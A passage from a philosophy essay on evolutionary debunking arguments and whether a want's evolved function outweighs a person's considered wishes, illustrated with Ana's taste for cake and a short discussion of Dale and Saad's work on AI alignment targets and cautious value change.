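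Debunking arguments count against any view on which an evolutionary origin gives a want authority. Dearnaley counts a want among a person's values because it is an evolved adaptation, while a debunker takes that same origin as a reason for doubt. Derek Parfit took a position between these. Kahane reports that Parfit thought it irrational to prefer great agony in the distant future to a weaker pain soon, and saw that this attitude has an obvious evolutionary explanation. But Parfit regarded the explanation as neutral, showing only that we can't defend the attitude by pointing out that everyone has it. Kahane thinks this understates the effect on beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because debunking the intuition may leave them with no support.

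A defender of the functional views can reply that Ana's friend wants to know what Ana values, not what is valuable. An example from Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) helps to show the difference. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should now stop trusting the belief, but you did hold it before you found out. Where a belief came from may affect whether you are entitled to it without affecting whether you hold it.

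If a man still wants his group to dominate its neighbours after thinking hard about it, that is one of his values, however bad it is and however he came by it. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose objective truths about value, since a process can fail to track the truth only if there is a truth to track. When Ana likes cake, she isn't claiming that cake is good independently of her liking it, so there is no such truth for her to get wrong.

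This reply protects the functional views from the debunker, but it doesn't show that function outweighs considered wishes. If the friend's question is descriptive, function matters only as evidence of what Ana wants, and what she thinks after reflection is also evidence, often better evidence. A defender who says that function should overrule what Ana thinks after reflection is claiming authority for function, and so has to answer the debunker.

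### How debunking returns

What people value is harder to separate from what is valuable in the case of considered wishes, because these depend on what a person would think if she knew more, and she might learn where her values came from. Dale and Saad discuss this for alignment targets, the values that AI systems should act on. If the target is moral, such as benefiting all sentient beings, debunking arguments could rule out some candidates, change the weights of others or lead people to reconsider ones they had dismissed. The most ambitious arguments would leave people unable to choose any target. Telling a system to follow the true moral theory would not avoid this problem, because choosing that target also relies on a judgement about value.

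Dale and Saad argue that even a system that simply aimed at what people prefer couldn't ignore all this, because people may want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about evolution. The same problem arises if a procedure sets the target, such as a vote or a way of combining preferences. For instance, people might decide to exclude preferences that rest wholly on debunked beliefs about outsiders.

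A view like Street's doesn't completely avoid the problem either. In an example from Dale and Saad, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief if she knew certain facts about evolution. If what is wrong depends on what she would think with full information, evidence for those facts is evidence that her belief is mistaken. Facts about function matter here because of how she would respond to them, and another person might learn the same facts and keep the belief.

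Dale and Saad also show that a value's origin is a poor guide to whether people cherish or repudiate it. An AI system might learn to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal loyalty. It might then stop giving special importance to friends and family, since that could come from the same source. Someone who loves her friends and is ashamed of her hostility to strangers can't use the origins of these attitudes to justify treating them differently.

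They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, while a right one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which would act only when enough members agreed. Most of its mistakes would then be failures to act, which people could correct later. This is sensible advice for a system that could do irreversible harm, but as a policy for handling uncertainty, it doesn't show that people's present values are right.

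### If Ana endorses the cake

Suppose Ana thinks about her evenings for a week. She believes the doctor, knows that her ancestors needed sugar more than she does, and decides she wants the cake and accepts the consequences. She regards all of her taste for sugar as her own, so k is 1 and she prefers cake by 2.20.

If the friend objects that the taste evolved to secure energy Ana doesn't need, she is repeating something Ana has already taken into account. But a new fact about function might make a difference. If biologists found that her craving was a response to not knowing when she would next eat, Ana might decide that she would rather keep her cupboards full and eat less cake. Or she might go on eating cake as before. The friend would have to see which she did, since the finding doesn't determine how Ana should take it.

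Facts about how the craving works can also show when to trust what Ana says. Kahane distinguishes finding good reasons for a belief after the event from rationalising it, where the original bias also shapes the supposed reasons. Suppose that hunger strengthens the craving and the craving colours her thinking. The friend considers it equally likely that Ana is content with the cake or merely tempted by it. With invented numbers (real ones would again take a normative assumption), 9 in 10 contented people would endorse the cake whenever anyone asked them, while 6 in 10 tempted people would endorse it before dinner and only 2 in 10 after it. If Ana endorses it before dinner, the probability that she is content rises to

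0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

If she endorses it after dinner, it rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82. So the friend should ask after dinner.

These are facts about Ana more than about her ancestors. Street notes that natural selection explains patterns across a population, such as why most people care about their families, but not why a particular person makes a particular judgement. The diet of Ana's ancestors may explain why people generally like sweet things, but it doesn't show whether Ana endorsed the cake because she had thought about it or because she was hungry.

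Suppose Ana had decided against the cake. Her appetite might be working properly, leading her to energy she needed after a month of missed lunches, and she might still want to get that energy from something else. The friend could then stop bringing cake without having to show that anything in Ana had malfunctioned.
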